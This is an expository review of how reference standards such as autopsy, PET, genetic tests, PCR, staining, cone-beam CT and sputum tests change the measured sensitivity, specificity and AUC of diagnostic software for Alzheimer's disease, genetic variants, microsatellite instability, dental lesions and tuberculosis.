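Some researchers want to go further and define the disease by test results. Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Noninvasive diagnosis of Alzheimer’s disease*, describe revised criteria under which an abnormal amyloid or tau test is enough for a diagnosis, even in someone with no symptoms, but object that nobody yet knows how many people with abnormal tests will develop dementia. The São Paulo autopsies support that objection, since 82 of the 665 people with normal cognition (12%) had enough plaques and tangles for a diagnosis. A program that flagged these 82 people would be correct if the target condition were Alzheimer's pathology, but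 all 82 would be false positives if it were dementia caused by Alzheimer's.

### How a perfect program would score

Suppose that 1,000 people have dementia and 400 of them have Alzheimer's pathology. A perfect program for detecting the pathology flags those 400. Doctors as accurate as the São Paulo panel diagnose Alzheimer's in 312 of the 400 and in 318 of the other 600. Scored against their diagnoses, the program appears 50% sensitive (312 of 630) and 76% specific (282 of 370). If the panel's printed sensitivity of 83% is used instead, the figures are 51% and 81%. These figures don't depend on whether the program's errors are independent of the doctors', because a perfect program makes none.

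The same calculation for the other standards gives higher scores:

| Standard | Accuracy against autopsy (sensitivity / specificity) | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect program | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical diagnosis, São Paulo | 78% / 47% | 50% | 76% |
| Clinical diagnosis, Munich | 77% / 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Amyloid PET or spinal fluid | 87% / 94% | 91% | 92% |

An exact copy of the São Paulo panel would again score 100% on both measures, this time with 406 wrong answers in 1,000.

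### A blood test with two scores

The blood protein p-tau217, a form of tau, rises as amyloid builds up. Gong, Timsina and colleagues (2025), in *High-sensitivity plasma proteomics reveals disease-specific signatures and predictive biomarkers of Alzheimer’s disease*, measured 123 proteins in blood from 3,232 people at a research centre in St. Louis. Combined with age and sex, p-tau217 had an AUC of 0.96 for distinguishing people with a positive amyloid PET scan from those with a negative one. Its AUC was 0.81 for distinguishing people with a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's from people with normal cognition.

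The two figures come from different groups within the study. The people who had a scan, about 300 in all, were 68 years old on average. The clinical comparison used 1,123 patients, whose average age was 77, and 1,596 healthy people, whose average age was 73. Differences in age and case mix may explain some of the gap.

Even so, wrong labels could explain the whole drop in AUC. In the US autopsies, about 80% of people diagnosed with Alzheimer's had the pathology, and in São Paulo about 88% of people with normal cognition did not. If labels are wrong at those rates, and the errors are unrelated to the blood test, an AUC of 0.96 falls to 0.81. The exact match with the observed drop is partly luck, since the error rates come from other populations and amyloid PET is not equivalent to autopsy, but labels with such error rates should produce a drop of about this size.

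The choice of standard also changed which blood test looked better. Gong and colleagues divided p-tau217 by a second protein, NPTXR. The ratio had a higher AUC than p-tau217 alone when the standard was doctors' diagnoses (0.86 compared with 0.81), but a slightly lower one when the standard was amyloid PET (0.93 compared with 0.96). Healthy people with more NPTXR were less likely to develop Alzheimer's symptoms later, so NPTXR may indicate who becomes ill rather than who has amyloid.

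The same biomarker can also score differently against different kinds of PET. *Targeted proteomic biomarker profiling using NULISA in a cohort enriched with risk* reports that, in another group of volunteers, p-tau217 had an AUC of 0.92 against amyloid PET and 0.86 against tau PET.

### Programs trained on diagnoses, scans and brains

The best-known dementia programs combine MRI scans with medical history, memory tests and other records. *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer's disease dementia assessment* (Qiu, Miller and colleagues, 2022) describes one trained on doctors' diagnoses and compares its predictions with autopsy findings in 110 people. *AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* (Xue, Kowshik and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger program that recognises ten causes of dementia. The paper uses data on 51,269 people and checks the program's estimated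 probability of Alzheimer's against PET scans and, for people who had died, against brain tissue.

Others use a more direct standard. *Physical activity in preclinical Alzheimer disease* describes a 2025 program that learned to predict PET results from similar records of 12,185 people. Wang (2025), in *Detecting Pathology‐Confirmed Neurodegenerative Patterns in Mixed‐Dementia*, trained a program on autopsy diagnoses, using MRI scans taken during life from 423 people with dementia and 361 controls. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used autopsy labels for six kinds of pathology and added clinical and genetic data to the scans.

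Wang reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is not interchangeable with the AUC.

| Program | Learned from | Scored against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Doctors' diagnoses | Doctors' diagnoses | AUC 0.77 for Alzheimer's against other dementias |
| Xue and colleagues | Doctors' diagnoses | Doctors' diagnoses | AUC 0.96 for ten causes, pooled |
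| Xue and colleagues | Doctors' diagnoses | PET scans | AUC about 0.70–0.79 for amyloid and 0.77–0.85 for tau (worked out from the published group comparisons) |
| The 2025 program | PET scans | PET scans | AUC 0.79 for amyloid and 0.84 for tau |
| Wang | Autopsy | Autopsy | Balanced accuracy 0.84 for Alzheimer's, 0.84 for vascular and 0.62 for Lewy body dementia |

The 0.96 pools every yes-or-no decision about every cause, and most of those are easy noes about rare diseases. The figure is 0.91 when each cause has equal weight, and it averages 0.78 for people with two causes at once. The PET figures concern a single disease and may include people who have amyloid but no symptoms, so the difference between the rows does not measure label error alone.

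Xue and colleagues found that, among the autopsied patients, the median probability of Alzheimer's that the program assigned rose with the Thal phase, the Braak stage and the plaque score. This is good evidence that the program detects something related to the disease. But a rising median doesn't show how many patients the program would misclassify, and a program that measured only the severity of dementia might produce the same trend.

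Better labels alone may not fix this. The program trained directly on PET results predicted them about as well as the doctor-trained program did at its best. The two studies used different people, but the similarity suggests that histories, memory tests and MRI contain only limited information about amyloid, whatever labels a program learns from. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis*, a 2026 review, points out that an MRI scan can reveal a patient's age, the hospital's scanner and the severity of the illness, all of which correlate with the diagnosis without identifying the pathology.

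Autopsy labels are also scarce. Wang had fewer than 800 people with autopsy labels to train on, while Xue and colleagues had more than 51,000 with clinical labels. A sensible compromise would be to train on the large clinical set and keep the autopsied patients for testing, reporting sensitivity and specificity for each disease.

### Four thresholds for the same brains

Pathologists can agree on the plaques and tangles in a brain and still disagree about whether the person had Alzheimer's, because they can use different cut-offs. Trudel and colleagues applied four cut-offs to their 6,363 brains. The loosest was the rule described above, which requires moderate or frequent plaques and Braak stage III or higher, and 69% of all the people with dementia met it. The strictest required frequent plaques and Braak stage V or VI, and 48% met it.

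Autopsy confirmed 80% of the 4,557 typical Alzheimer's diagnoses under the loosest cut-off for pathology and 58% under the strictest, so about 1,000 diagnoses were right or wrong depending on the cut-off. The implied specificity of the doctors' diagnosis falls from roughly 55% to roughly 43% under the strictest cut-off, because it counts people with milder pathology as not having the disease.

A program's score would shift in the same way. Which cut-off is better depends on the purpose. Someone testing a drug that removes amyloid might want to find everyone with moderate plaques, while someone trying to explain a patient's severe dementia might prefer the strict rule, because late-stage tangles were linked to dementia far more strongly than middle-stage ones in the São Paulo data. After adjustment for other brain lesions, Braak stages V and VI multiplied the odds of worse cognition by about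 11, and stages III and IV by 1.8.

The cut-off makes less difference for rarer forms of Alzheimer's. Among patients whose disease began with trouble interpreting what they saw, autopsy confirmed between 81% and 96% of diagnoses. A test set with many such patients would make clinical labels look more reliable than they are for ordinary memory loss.

### Who has an autopsy, and when

In the decade that Suemoto and colleagues studied, 650,837 people died in São Paulo. The city's autopsy service examined 16% of them, and only 1,092 people entered the study. The service handles natural deaths whose cause is unclear, many of them from heart disease, so the sample probably overrepresents vascular damage. The US centres have a different bias because they depend on volunteers who join a research programme and agree to donate their brains. Those volunteers averaged 16 years of education, compared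 with 4 in São Paulo.

Under the same rule, 46% of the São Paulo patients with dementia had Alzheimer's pathology, compared with 69% of the US patients. When a program is tested against an imperfect standard such as clinical diagnosis, a difference in prevalence that large is enough to change its measured sensitivity and specificity.

Another problem is the delay before autopsy. In the US data, an average of 22 months passed between the last clinic visit and death. Suppose a perfect program classifies 1,000 people, flagging the 400 with Alzheimer's pathology and clearing the other 600. If one in ten of those 600 develops the pathology before dying, the autopsies find 460 cases and the program's sensitivity appears to be 87%, even though all 60 people it seems to have missed were free of the pathology when it classified them. Researchers could include only people who died soon after their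 scan, but those people would be older and sicker than the patients who need a diagnosis.

### Brains with more than one disease

Of the 132 São Paulo patients with dementia and Alzheimer's pathology, 61 had a second diagnosis, most often vascular disease or Lewy bodies. If researchers give each brain a single label, they will count it as an error when a program finds the second disease.

Vöglein and colleagues gave each brain one label, which made the diagnosis of motor neuron disease look less accurate than it was. Doctors had diagnosed the disease in 20 people, and autopsy found it in 18 of them, but it was the label for only 10. Nine of the other ten brains were labelled as frontotemporal degeneration, and eight of those nine also had motor neuron disease.

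Recording each disease separately, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues did, avoids this error but doesn't show which disease caused the symptoms. Some people with the pathology of Alzheimer's have a normal memory. Conversely, 43 of the 304 São Paulo patients with dementia (14%) had too little damage for any diagnosis. Depression, heavy drinking or another illness could explain ten of those cases, but the rest had no obvious cause.

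### Causes of death from interviews with relatives

The São Paulo panel's method is used much more widely. In countries where many people die at home without seeing a doctor, health workers interview relatives about the final illness, in what is called a *verbal autopsy*. A doctor or a program such as InterVA, InSilicoVA or Tariff then assigns a cause of death, and governments use the totals to estimate how many people die of malaria, stroke and other diseases.

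Researchers can score these programs against doctors who read the same interviews. This is cheap and works for any death, but the doctor and the program can make the same mistake. If a relative never noticed a fever, both may miss malaria, and their agreement will count as a success.

Hospital deaths offer a stronger standard because laboratory results and scans can confirm the cause. But the relatives of hospital patients have often heard the diagnosis from staff and may repeat it in the interview, so a program can score well by using that diagnosis, which it could not do for someone who died at home. Hospital patients also tend to die of different causes than people who die at home.

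Pathologists can instead take needle samples from several organs soon after death. This gives the most direct evidence, and many families accept it more readily than a full autopsy. It still requires consent and quick access to the body. The needle can also miss the diseased part, and finding an infection does not prove that it killed the person.

The measured accuracy of an interview depends as much on what it is used to establish as on the reference standard. In earlier work by the São Paulo group, interviews with relatives were 87% sensitive and 84% specific for detecting dementia. The panel was much less accurate when it used the interviews to decide which disease had caused the dementia.

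A program can also get the total right while misclassifying many individual deaths. Suppose that malaria causes 100 of 1,000 deaths, and a program misses 20 of them but wrongly attributes 20 other deaths to malaria, so its total is still 100. If malaria deaths then fall to 50 of 1,000 and the program's error rates stay the same, it will correctly identify 40 of the 50 and wrongly add about 21 others, for a total of 61. The government would see a fall of 39% when the true fall was 50%.

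## When is a genetic test the right standard?

Doctors can use a genetic test at any age, without waiting for an autopsy. It shows whether a person's DNA contains a particular variant, meaning a difference from the usual sequence. It doesn't show that the variant causes disease, or that the carrier is ill or ever will be. A genetic test is therefore a good reference standard when the target condition is the variant itself. It is also a good standard for an illness if nearly every carrier develops the illness and nearly every patient has the variant.

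The share of carriers who develop the disease is called *penetrance*. A *variant of uncertain significance* is one that the evidence does not show to be either harmful or harmless. *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* (Tejura, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts their share at over 90% of missense variants (those that swap one building block of a protein for another) in about 4,000 disease genes.

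### Carriers who are well and patients without a variant

A genetic test is close to an ideal standard for Huntington's disease. The disease results from extra copies of a short repeated sequence in one gene, and people with 40 or more copies almost always fall ill if they live long enough. But most carriers stay well until middle age, so a program that looks for early symptoms would appear to miss many 20-year-old carriers who have none yet.

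A genetic test would be a poor reference standard for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. *Evaluation of polygenic scores for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy in the general population* covers 318,945 volunteers in the UK Biobank research project. Of these, 640 carried a harmful or probably harmful variant in one of eight heart-muscle genes, 336 had the disease, and 43 were in both groups. Penetrance, the share of carriers who had the disease, was 6.7%, and 87% of the patients had none of these variants. A program that detected the disease perfectly from heart tracings would have a measured sensitivity of only 6.7% against the genetic test, because it would flag 43 of the 640 carriers. Its measured specificity would be 99.9%.

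Penetrance also depends on how researchers find the carriers. *Revisiting the Genetics of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* cites a meta-analysis that estimated penetrance at about 57% among relatives of known patients and about 11% among carriers found in the general population. Relatives share other genes with the patient, which may explain part of the difference. In the UK Biobank data, penetrance was 17.2% among the fifth of carriers with the most unfavourable common variants and 2.3% among the fifth with the least. A genetic standard that works tolerably in a family clinic could therefore perform badly in a screening programme.

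Variants of uncertain significance also make it harder to use a genetic test as the standard for familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form of high cholesterol. The percentages in *Genetic Spectrum of Lithuanian Familial Hypercholesterolemia Patients* imply that, of 172 patients with a clinical diagnosis, 53 had a harmful or probably harmful variant and another 19 had one of uncertain significance. A program that identified exactly those 53 would be 100% sensitive if researchers counted uncertain variants as negative, but 74% sensitive if they counted them as positive.

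Researchers can also drop the uncertain cases, as *Integrated Clinical, Molecular, and Machine Learning Assessment of Familial Hypercholesterolemia* did. Its classifiers used routine clinical data and identified carriers better than two standard sets of clinical criteria. But the paper warns that a negative genetic test does not rule out the disease, so some of the classifiers' false positives may have the disease. *An 8-SNP LDL Cholesterol Polygenic Score* describes a small Romanian series in which only 2 of 10 patients with a "definite" clinical diagnosis had a variant that the test could detect.

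Some clinical criteria also include the genetic result. Under the widely used Dutch criteria, printed in *Unveiling Familial Hypercholesterolemia*, a harmful variant scores 8 points and any total above 8 is a definite diagnosis. A carrier therefore needs one more point, which a mildly raised cholesterol level provides. Anyone comparing these criteria with a genetic test has to leave out the 8 points to avoid incorporation bias.

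### Recognising a syndrome from a photograph

Many genetic syndromes alter the face. *AI-Based Facial Phenotyping Supports a Shared Molecular Axis* describes DeepGestalt, a program that locates landmarks in a photograph, divides the face into regions, analyses each with a neural network and combines the results into a ranked list of 30 syndromes. A related program, GestaltMatcher, converts each face into a set of numbers and measures how close it is to the faces of known patients. The version described in *Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2* was trained on the faces of people with one of 274 single-gene disorders.

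A genetic test is a sensible standard for these programs because it doesn't use the photograph. But a program's measured sensitivity can depend on which patients get tested. Suppose 100 children have a syndrome, and 60 of them have the typical face while 40 look ordinary. Doctors order the genetic test for 50 of the first group but only 10 of the second. A program that recognises 90% of the typical faces and 30% of the ordinary ones will identify 48 of the 60 confirmed patients, a sensitivity of 80%, but its sensitivity among all 100 children is 66%.

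Children whose genetic test found nothing or only an uncertain variant are missing too. If the test set contains only confirmed patients, it also leaves out children without a syndrome. The study can then measure how often the right syndrome is on the list of 30, but not how often the program suggests a syndrome for a child who has none. Adding healthy children only partly fixes this. According to *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to the Craniofacial Recapitulation of Crisponi/Cold-Induced Sweating Syndrome*, a third program, Facial D-Score, was trained to separate unaffected children from children who had both a rare genetic disease and unusual features. Those two groups leave out children with a genetic disease and an ordinary face, as well as healthy children who look unusual.

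People with variants in the same gene don't necessarily have similar faces. In *Comprehensive Assessment of the KDM2B‐Associated Neurodevelopmental Disorder and the 12q24.31 Microdeletion Syndrome*, the program GestaltMatcher rated 97.5% of face pairs as similar when the variants lay in one part of the KDM2B gene, and 36.4% when they lay in another. The groups had only seven and four people, but if the pattern is real, testing the program against gene labels alone would count actual differences between patients' faces as errors by the program.

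The genetic test is also not always independent, because laboratories count a patient's symptoms and features as evidence when they decide whether a variant is harmful. If the program's suggestion influenced how a doctor described the child, it may also have influenced the reference standard.

### Three tests for one DNA-repair defect

Certain proteins correct copying errors in DNA, a process called *mismatch repair*. When it fails in a tumour, short repeated sequences called microsatellites change length, which is known as microsatellite instability (MSI). MSI makes a tumour more likely to respond to immunotherapy and can be a sign of Lynch syndrome, an inherited tendency to develop cancer. Several programs predict MSI from an ordinary stained tumour slide, and developers score them against one of three tests.

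| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Protein staining | Whether four repair proteins are present | A protein that is present but doesn't work |
| PCR | The length of a few microsatellites | Tumours without the protein MSH6, whose work another protein partly takes over |
| Sequencing | Many microsatellites at once | Unstable tumours when the sample contains few cancer cells |

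Staining and DNA-based tests usually agree. *Optimizing early-phase immunotherapy trials* gives disagreement rates of 1–10% in older studies and 0.3–1.6% in recent ones. The rate is higher in some groups. In *Clinical application of FIGO 2023 staging system of endometrial cancer*, staining and sequencing disagreed on 38 endometrial cancers, or 7.6%. *Lynch Syndrome as a Spectrum of Four Distinct Genetic Disorders* cites a rate of 19.3%, with most of the disagreement in tumours linked to MSH6.

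Some disagreements between tests are due to error. *Microsatellite Instability* describes 1,085 patients with colorectal cancer, 25 of whom had conflicting staining and PCR results. Experts resolved seven of these cases, mostly by finding that poor staining or too few tumour cells had led to a misreading. The other 18 (1.7% of all patients) still conflicted. In 15 of them, a repair protein was missing but the microsatellites were stable, so each test probably gave the correct result for what it measures.

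PCR and staining disagree on only 1.7% of tumours, but these disagreements fall mostly on the small group of positive tumours. Suppose 130 of the 1,085 tumours (12%, a typical share for colorectal cancer) are positive by PCR. Staining is negative in 3 of these and positive in 15 of the PCR-negative tumours, so 142 are positive by staining.

| Program | Sensitivity / specificity against PCR | Sensitivity / specificity against staining |
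|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of PCR | 100% / 100% | 89% / 99.7% |
| Exact copy of staining | 98% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
| 95% sensitive and 92% specific against PCR | 95% / 92% | 86% / 92% |

The last row assumes that the program classifies the 18 disputed tumours as it does others with the same PCR result. If their appearance instead reflects the missing protein, the program's accuracy measured against staining would be higher than the table shows.

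Published accuracy figures therefore need the name of the reference test beside them. Of the 17 studies reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Microsatellite Instability and KRAS, BRAF Mutations*, eight used PCR, five used staining and three used both. A single test set can also mix labels from both methods. In the SurGen collection, used in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026), the label comes from PCR where a PCR result exists and from staining otherwise.

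The choice of test can't explain the largest differences in accuracy between programs. *Deepath-MSI* reports 95% sensitivity and 91% specificity in a real-world group of patients, while *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* reports 96–98% sensitivity and 46–47% specificity. In the example above, changing the test moved specificity by less than two points.

For finding Lynch syndrome, staining has an advantage over PCR in tumours that have lost only MSH6, because these may appear stable on PCR. For choosing immunotherapy, patients' responses to treatment could show which test is the better standard, but so far they have not. *The Role of MSI Testing Methodology and Its Heterogeneity* found that tumours shrank or disappeared in 55–58% of patients who tested positive, whichever test was used. The rate was 62.5% in patients positive by both staining and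 PCR, but the differences were too small to favour any one method.

### Labels that contain earlier predictions

Other programs predict whether a missense variant is harmful. Developers usually score them against ClinVar, a public database to which laboratories submit their classifications of variants. A test that detects the variant doesn't show whether it is harmful, so the reference standard is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence.

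Laboratories can add up that evidence in points. Under the system that Tejura and colleagues describe, a variant with 0 to 5 points is uncertain, one with 6 to 9 is likely harmful, and one with 10 or more is harmful. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* explains that a computer prediction adds 1, 2 or 4 points, depending on its strength. Suppose a variant has 5 points from other evidence and a program's prediction adds 2. The laboratory reports the variant as likely harmful, and ClinVar lists it that way. If researchers later score the same program against ClinVar, the result has incorporation bias, which geneticists call circularity.

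Circularity can also arise in training. A program may be tested on variants it was trained on, or it may learn which genes usually have harmful variants. Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, avoided the first problem by scoring 60 programs on 10,456 variants that had no published classification when the programs were trained. They also tested a rule that gave every variant in a gene the same score, based on how many of that gene's known variants were harmful. The rule had an AUC of 0.74, even though it cannot distinguish between variants in the same gene. The best programs reached 0.92, and they used a variant's frequency in the population as an input, which laboratories also use as evidence that a variant is harmless.

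When Rastogi and colleagues balanced the harmful and harmless variants within each gene, many programs' scores fell, but the scores of programs that had not trained on clinical labels stayed about the same. Some of the imbalance is biological, since some genes tolerate change better than others, so balancing may remove a little real skill along with the shortcut of judging a variant by its gene.

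Muneeb and Ascher (2026), in *AnnotateMissense*, show how large the combined effect can be. Their program's inputs include population frequencies and the scores of many earlier programs. They measured its agreement with ClinVar by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. It scored 0.94 in cross-validation, and the best version without those two kinds of input scored 0.76. That drop alone doesn't prove circularity, because the earlier programs also contain real knowledge about proteins. But the full program also scored only 0.76 on 298,353 variants from a newer release of ClinVar. The newer variants may be harder to classify, but the score of 0.94 was probably inflated. Even the full program's score on the newer variants may be too high, because predictions may have contributed to their labels.

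One remedy is to keep only the best-supported labels, but this leaves very little data. Only 47 of the variants Rastogi and colleagues studied had matching classifications from more than one laboratory.

### Measuring the protein instead

Laboratory experiments offer a standard that does not depend on predictions. In *deep mutational scanning*, researchers make thousands of versions of one protein, each with a single change, put them into cells and measure how well each version works. They may measure how fast the cells grow or how much of the protein survives.

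Livesey and Marsh (2025), in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays*, compared the output of 97 programs with functional assay measurements for 36 human proteins. They left out variants listed in ClinVar or in gnomAD, a database of population variation, because the programs might have been trained on them. They compared variants only within the same protein, so a program could not score better by rating variants in disease-linked genes as more harmful. For each pair of programs, they counted how often each one's ranking of the variants matched the measurements more closely.

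They then repeated the contest with clinical labels, without removing variants that the programs had trained on. SNPred and MetaRNN, both trained on clinical labels, came first and second. They had come 13th and 18th against the laboratory measurements, behind programs such as CPT-1, the overall winner of that contest, which had never used human variants. Among programs that had never used human variants, each program's share of comparisons won was almost the same in both contests, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.84 among programs trained on clinical labels.

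The trained programs might have learned something about disease that the experiments don't measure. Livesey and Marsh doubt this because of the results for VARITY, whose developers used clinical labels but took great care to limit bias. VARITY did no better on the clinical labels than would be expected from its laboratory results. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from one family of programs.

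Laboratory measurements have errors of their own. A variant may leave the measured function intact and cause disease in another way. In *Why variant effect predictors and multiplexed assays agree and disagree* (Livesey and Marsh, 2026), different experiments on the same protein had an average correlation of only 0.61. Prediction programs correlated at 0.84 with one another and at 0.43 with the experiments. The programs' close agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because most rely on the same information about how proteins evolved. Experiments on many proteins can show which program is better, but they don't give the sensitivity or specificity that a doctor would need.

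Tejura and colleagues instead used a database that lists all the evidence behind each classification. They removed the points from predictions and experiments and kept the 194 variants that still had enough evidence to be classified. Their method, which combines experiments with a program called REVEL, contradicted 2.2% of these labels, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ClinVar labels. The 2.2% is only a few variants, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Most ClinVar entries can't be checked this way until laboratories record which evidence they used, as Rastogi and colleagues urge them to do.

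## What happens when image-reading software is checked against a better scan or a laboratory test?

Researchers can test programs that read medical images against a second scan or a laboratory sample, much as geneticists can test a prediction program against measurements of the protein itself. Using this reference standard instead of a doctor's reading of the same image can reveal lesions that the doctor and the program would both miss.

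Suppose a better scan finds 100 lesions, and doctors reading the X-rays find 60 of them and raise no false alarms. A program flags 90% of the lesions the doctors found and 5% of those they missed, or 54 plus 2. Its sensitivity is 90% when measured against the doctors' readings, but only 56% when measured against the better scan.

### A dental program that scored 92% and 48%

An infection inside a tooth can dissolve the bone around the tip of the root. Dentists call this apical periodontitis, and it appears as a dark spot on an X-ray. An X-ray flattens the jaw into one picture, so dense outer bone or a neighbouring root can hide the spot. In cone-beam CT, a scanner circles the head and a computer builds a three-dimensional image that a dentist can view slice by slice. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* cites a study of 67 teeth from human cadavers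 that used the tissue itself as the standard. A single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the lesions, and cone-beam CT revealed 89%.

The same review compares two evaluations of Diagnocat, a commercial program that reads dental images. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Periapical Periodontitis* (Issa, Jaber and colleagues, 2023) reported a sensitivity of 92.3% when the program was checked against one expert and one trainee reading the same X-rays. *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs* (Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci, 2025) used cone-beam CT as the standard and reported 47.9%. According to the review, the two studies also differ in size, design, patients and test conditions, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the choice of standard.

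That warning is justified, because the percentages that Issa and colleagues report imply that only 13 of their 60 teeth were diseased and that the program found 12 of them. With so few diseased teeth, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to nearly 100%. The program has also scored much lower when checked against human readings of the same images it analyzed. *Deep Learning-Based Periapical Lesion Detection on Panoramic Radiographs* reports a sensitivity of 78%, even though every lesion in the study was clearly visible on the X-ray.

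Allihaibi and colleagues' own data allow a better comparison, because two endodontists (root canal specialists) also read the X-rays of all 339 teeth without seeing the CT. The published counts give the program's accuracy against each standard on identical teeth:

| Standard | Diseased teeth | Program's sensitivity | Program's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endodontists reading the same X-rays | 84 | 68% | 96% |
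| Other endodontists reading cone-beam CT | 121 | 48% | 95% |

Changing the standard therefore lowered sensitivity by 20 points, a little under half of the 44-point gap between the two studies. The choice of threshold mattered about as much. When Allihaibi and colleagues lowered the minimum probability for reporting a lesion from 50% to 30%, the program's sensitivity against CT rose to 70% and its specificity fell to 78%.

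The endodontists missed 42 of the 121 lesions on the X-rays, and the program missed 41 of those 42. If their errors had been independent, the program would have missed about 22 of the 42. The correlation between their answers on the diseased teeth is about 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the chest X-ray program in Kim and colleagues' health-screening study. Allihaibi and colleagues suggest that the program's limits come from those of the experts who labelled its training X-rays.

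The dental review offers a formula for estimating how such a program would do against an independent standard. It assumes that the program treats a lesion that readers miss just as it treats a healthy tooth:

Sensitivity for disease = (sensitivity against readers × readers' own sensitivity) + (false-alarm rate × share of lesions that readers miss)

If a program has a reported sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 98%, and readers see only 27% of lesions, the formula gives a true sensitivity of 26%. The review presents this as a scenario rather than a correction, because nobody can check the assumption without an independent standard. Allihaibi and colleagues had such a standard and measured a sensitivity of 48%. The formula predicts 46% from their figures, so on these teeth the program behaved very much like a copy of a human reader.

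### When the other image is worse

Checking software against a separate image helps only if that image is better than the one the software read. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence in detecting periapical lesions*, Albochi, Kamel and colleagues (2026) gave Diagnocat cone-beam CT scans of 177 teeth instead of X-rays. They scored it against endodontists who read the same CT scans and against a researcher who read ordinary X-rays of the same teeth.

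| Standard | Diseased teeth | Program's sensitivity | Program's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endodontists reading the same CT scans | 101 | 84% | 93% |
| Ordinary X-rays | 65 | 89% | 71% |

The program produced 32 false positives when checked against the X-rays. The published counts imply that 27 of these were lesions that the endodontists could see on CT. Albochi and colleagues say the low specificity may mean that the program mistakes normal anatomy for disease, but their CT readings support that explanation for only the other five teeth.

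The 84% and 93% figures have the opposite weakness, because the program and the endodontists used the same scans. Cone-beam CT missed about one lesion in nine in the cadaver study, and both the program and the endodontists would miss a lesion that did not show on their shared scan.

### Three ways to find tuberculosis in sputum

A laboratory test can diagnose a disease without images. Tuberculosis of the lungs often leaves marks on a chest X-ray, and most patients can also cough up sputum for a laboratory to examine with any of three common tests.

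| Test | What it detects | Time | What it can miss | What can make it wrongly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smear | Stained bacteria under a microscope | Hours | Disease with few bacteria in the sputum | Related bacteria that take the same stain |
| Culture | Bacteria that grow in the laboratory | Weeks | Bacteria weakened by antibiotics | Bacteria from another patient's sample |
| Xpert | DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium | About two hours | Samples with very little DNA | DNA left by dead bacteria |

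Smear is less sensitive than Xpert or culture. *The New Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra* reports that Xpert detected tuberculosis in 66% of smear-negative samples from patients with culture-confirmed disease, and a newer version called Ultra detected it in 79%. Ultra needs about 16 bacteria per millilitre of sputum, compared with 113 for Xpert. *Added Value of Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra for Diagnosis of Pulmonary Tuberculosis* cites two studies in which this extra sensitivity came with lower specificity than Xpert's when culture was the standard, partly because neither test can tell living bacteria from dead ones.

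Culture can also miss tuberculosis. *Performance of Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra for diagnosis of pulmonary and extra-pulmonary tuberculosis* describes 73 patients in Brussels who had a positive Ultra result and a negative culture. Doctors found clear clinical evidence of active tuberculosis in 82% of them. Most of these cases were outside the lungs, where a chest X-ray would be little help.

Laboratory tests for tuberculosis give different results often enough to change who counts as a case. In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) tested 12 commercial programs on chest X-rays from 774 South Africans. They counted anyone with a positive culture or a clearly positive Xpert Ultra result as having tuberculosis, which gave 258 cases. The test results in their table imply that only 128 of these people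 were clearly positive on both. If culture alone had been the standard, 69 of the 258 would not have counted as cases.

### Chest X-ray programs scored against readers and against sputum

A program can score almost as well against sputum tests as against radiologists' readings. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yunus, Pujitresnani and colleagues (2026) tested CAD4TB, a Dutch program, on patients with suspected tuberculosis at a hospital in Jakarta. Its AUC was 0.790 against one radiologist's readings and 0.805 against another's. Against sputum smear results it was 0.778, or 0.767 when they included only patients whose smear and X-ray were at most seven days apart.

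The fall is too small to mean much, because only 46 of the 600 patients had a positive smear and the interval around 0.778 is 0.712 to 0.844. Using smear as the standard also biases the results. It finds mainly patients with many bacteria, who tend to have more visible lung damage, and this raises a program's measured sensitivity. Patients with tuberculosis but a negative smear count as healthy, so every one that the program flags lowers its measured specificity. These two biases may partly cancel out in the AUC.

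The drop was larger in a screening programme in Cambodia. In *Applicability of artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection (AI–CAD) for pulmonary tuberculosis*, Okada, Yamada and colleagues (2024) scored prototype Fujifilm software against an experienced chest physician and against the Xpert laboratory test. The AUC was 0.93 against the physician's judgement that an X-ray suggested tuberculosis, and 0.86 against Xpert. With the threshold set for 90% sensitivity, specificity was 84% against the physician and 62% against Xpert. The World Health Organization asks for at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity from a test of this kind, so the software met the target only when scored against the physician.

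Much of that drop may come from a change in which patients were included. The physician read all 8,386 X-rays, but only 1,371 people had an Xpert test, most of them because a local doctor had found their X-ray suspicious. The comparison with Xpert therefore left out thousands of people with normal X-rays, who are easy to classify. The physician's specificity against Xpert was 78% among the people tested, but it would be 94% for everyone if none of the other 7,015 had tuberculosis. The program's specificity would probably rise as well. Age mattered more than the choice of standard, since the program's AUC against Xpert was 0.91 for people under 65 and 0.80 for older people.

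Comparisons between studies are harder still to interpret. In *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested a Chinese program, JF CXR-1, on 3,705 outpatients at rural health centres. Measured against an expert panel, its sensitivity was 92.1% and its specificity was 94.5%. Qin and colleagues tested JF CXR-2, which uses the same algorithm, against culture and Xpert Ultra. Its sensitivity was 86.0% at the same threshold, and its specificity was 70.0% at a slightly lower one.

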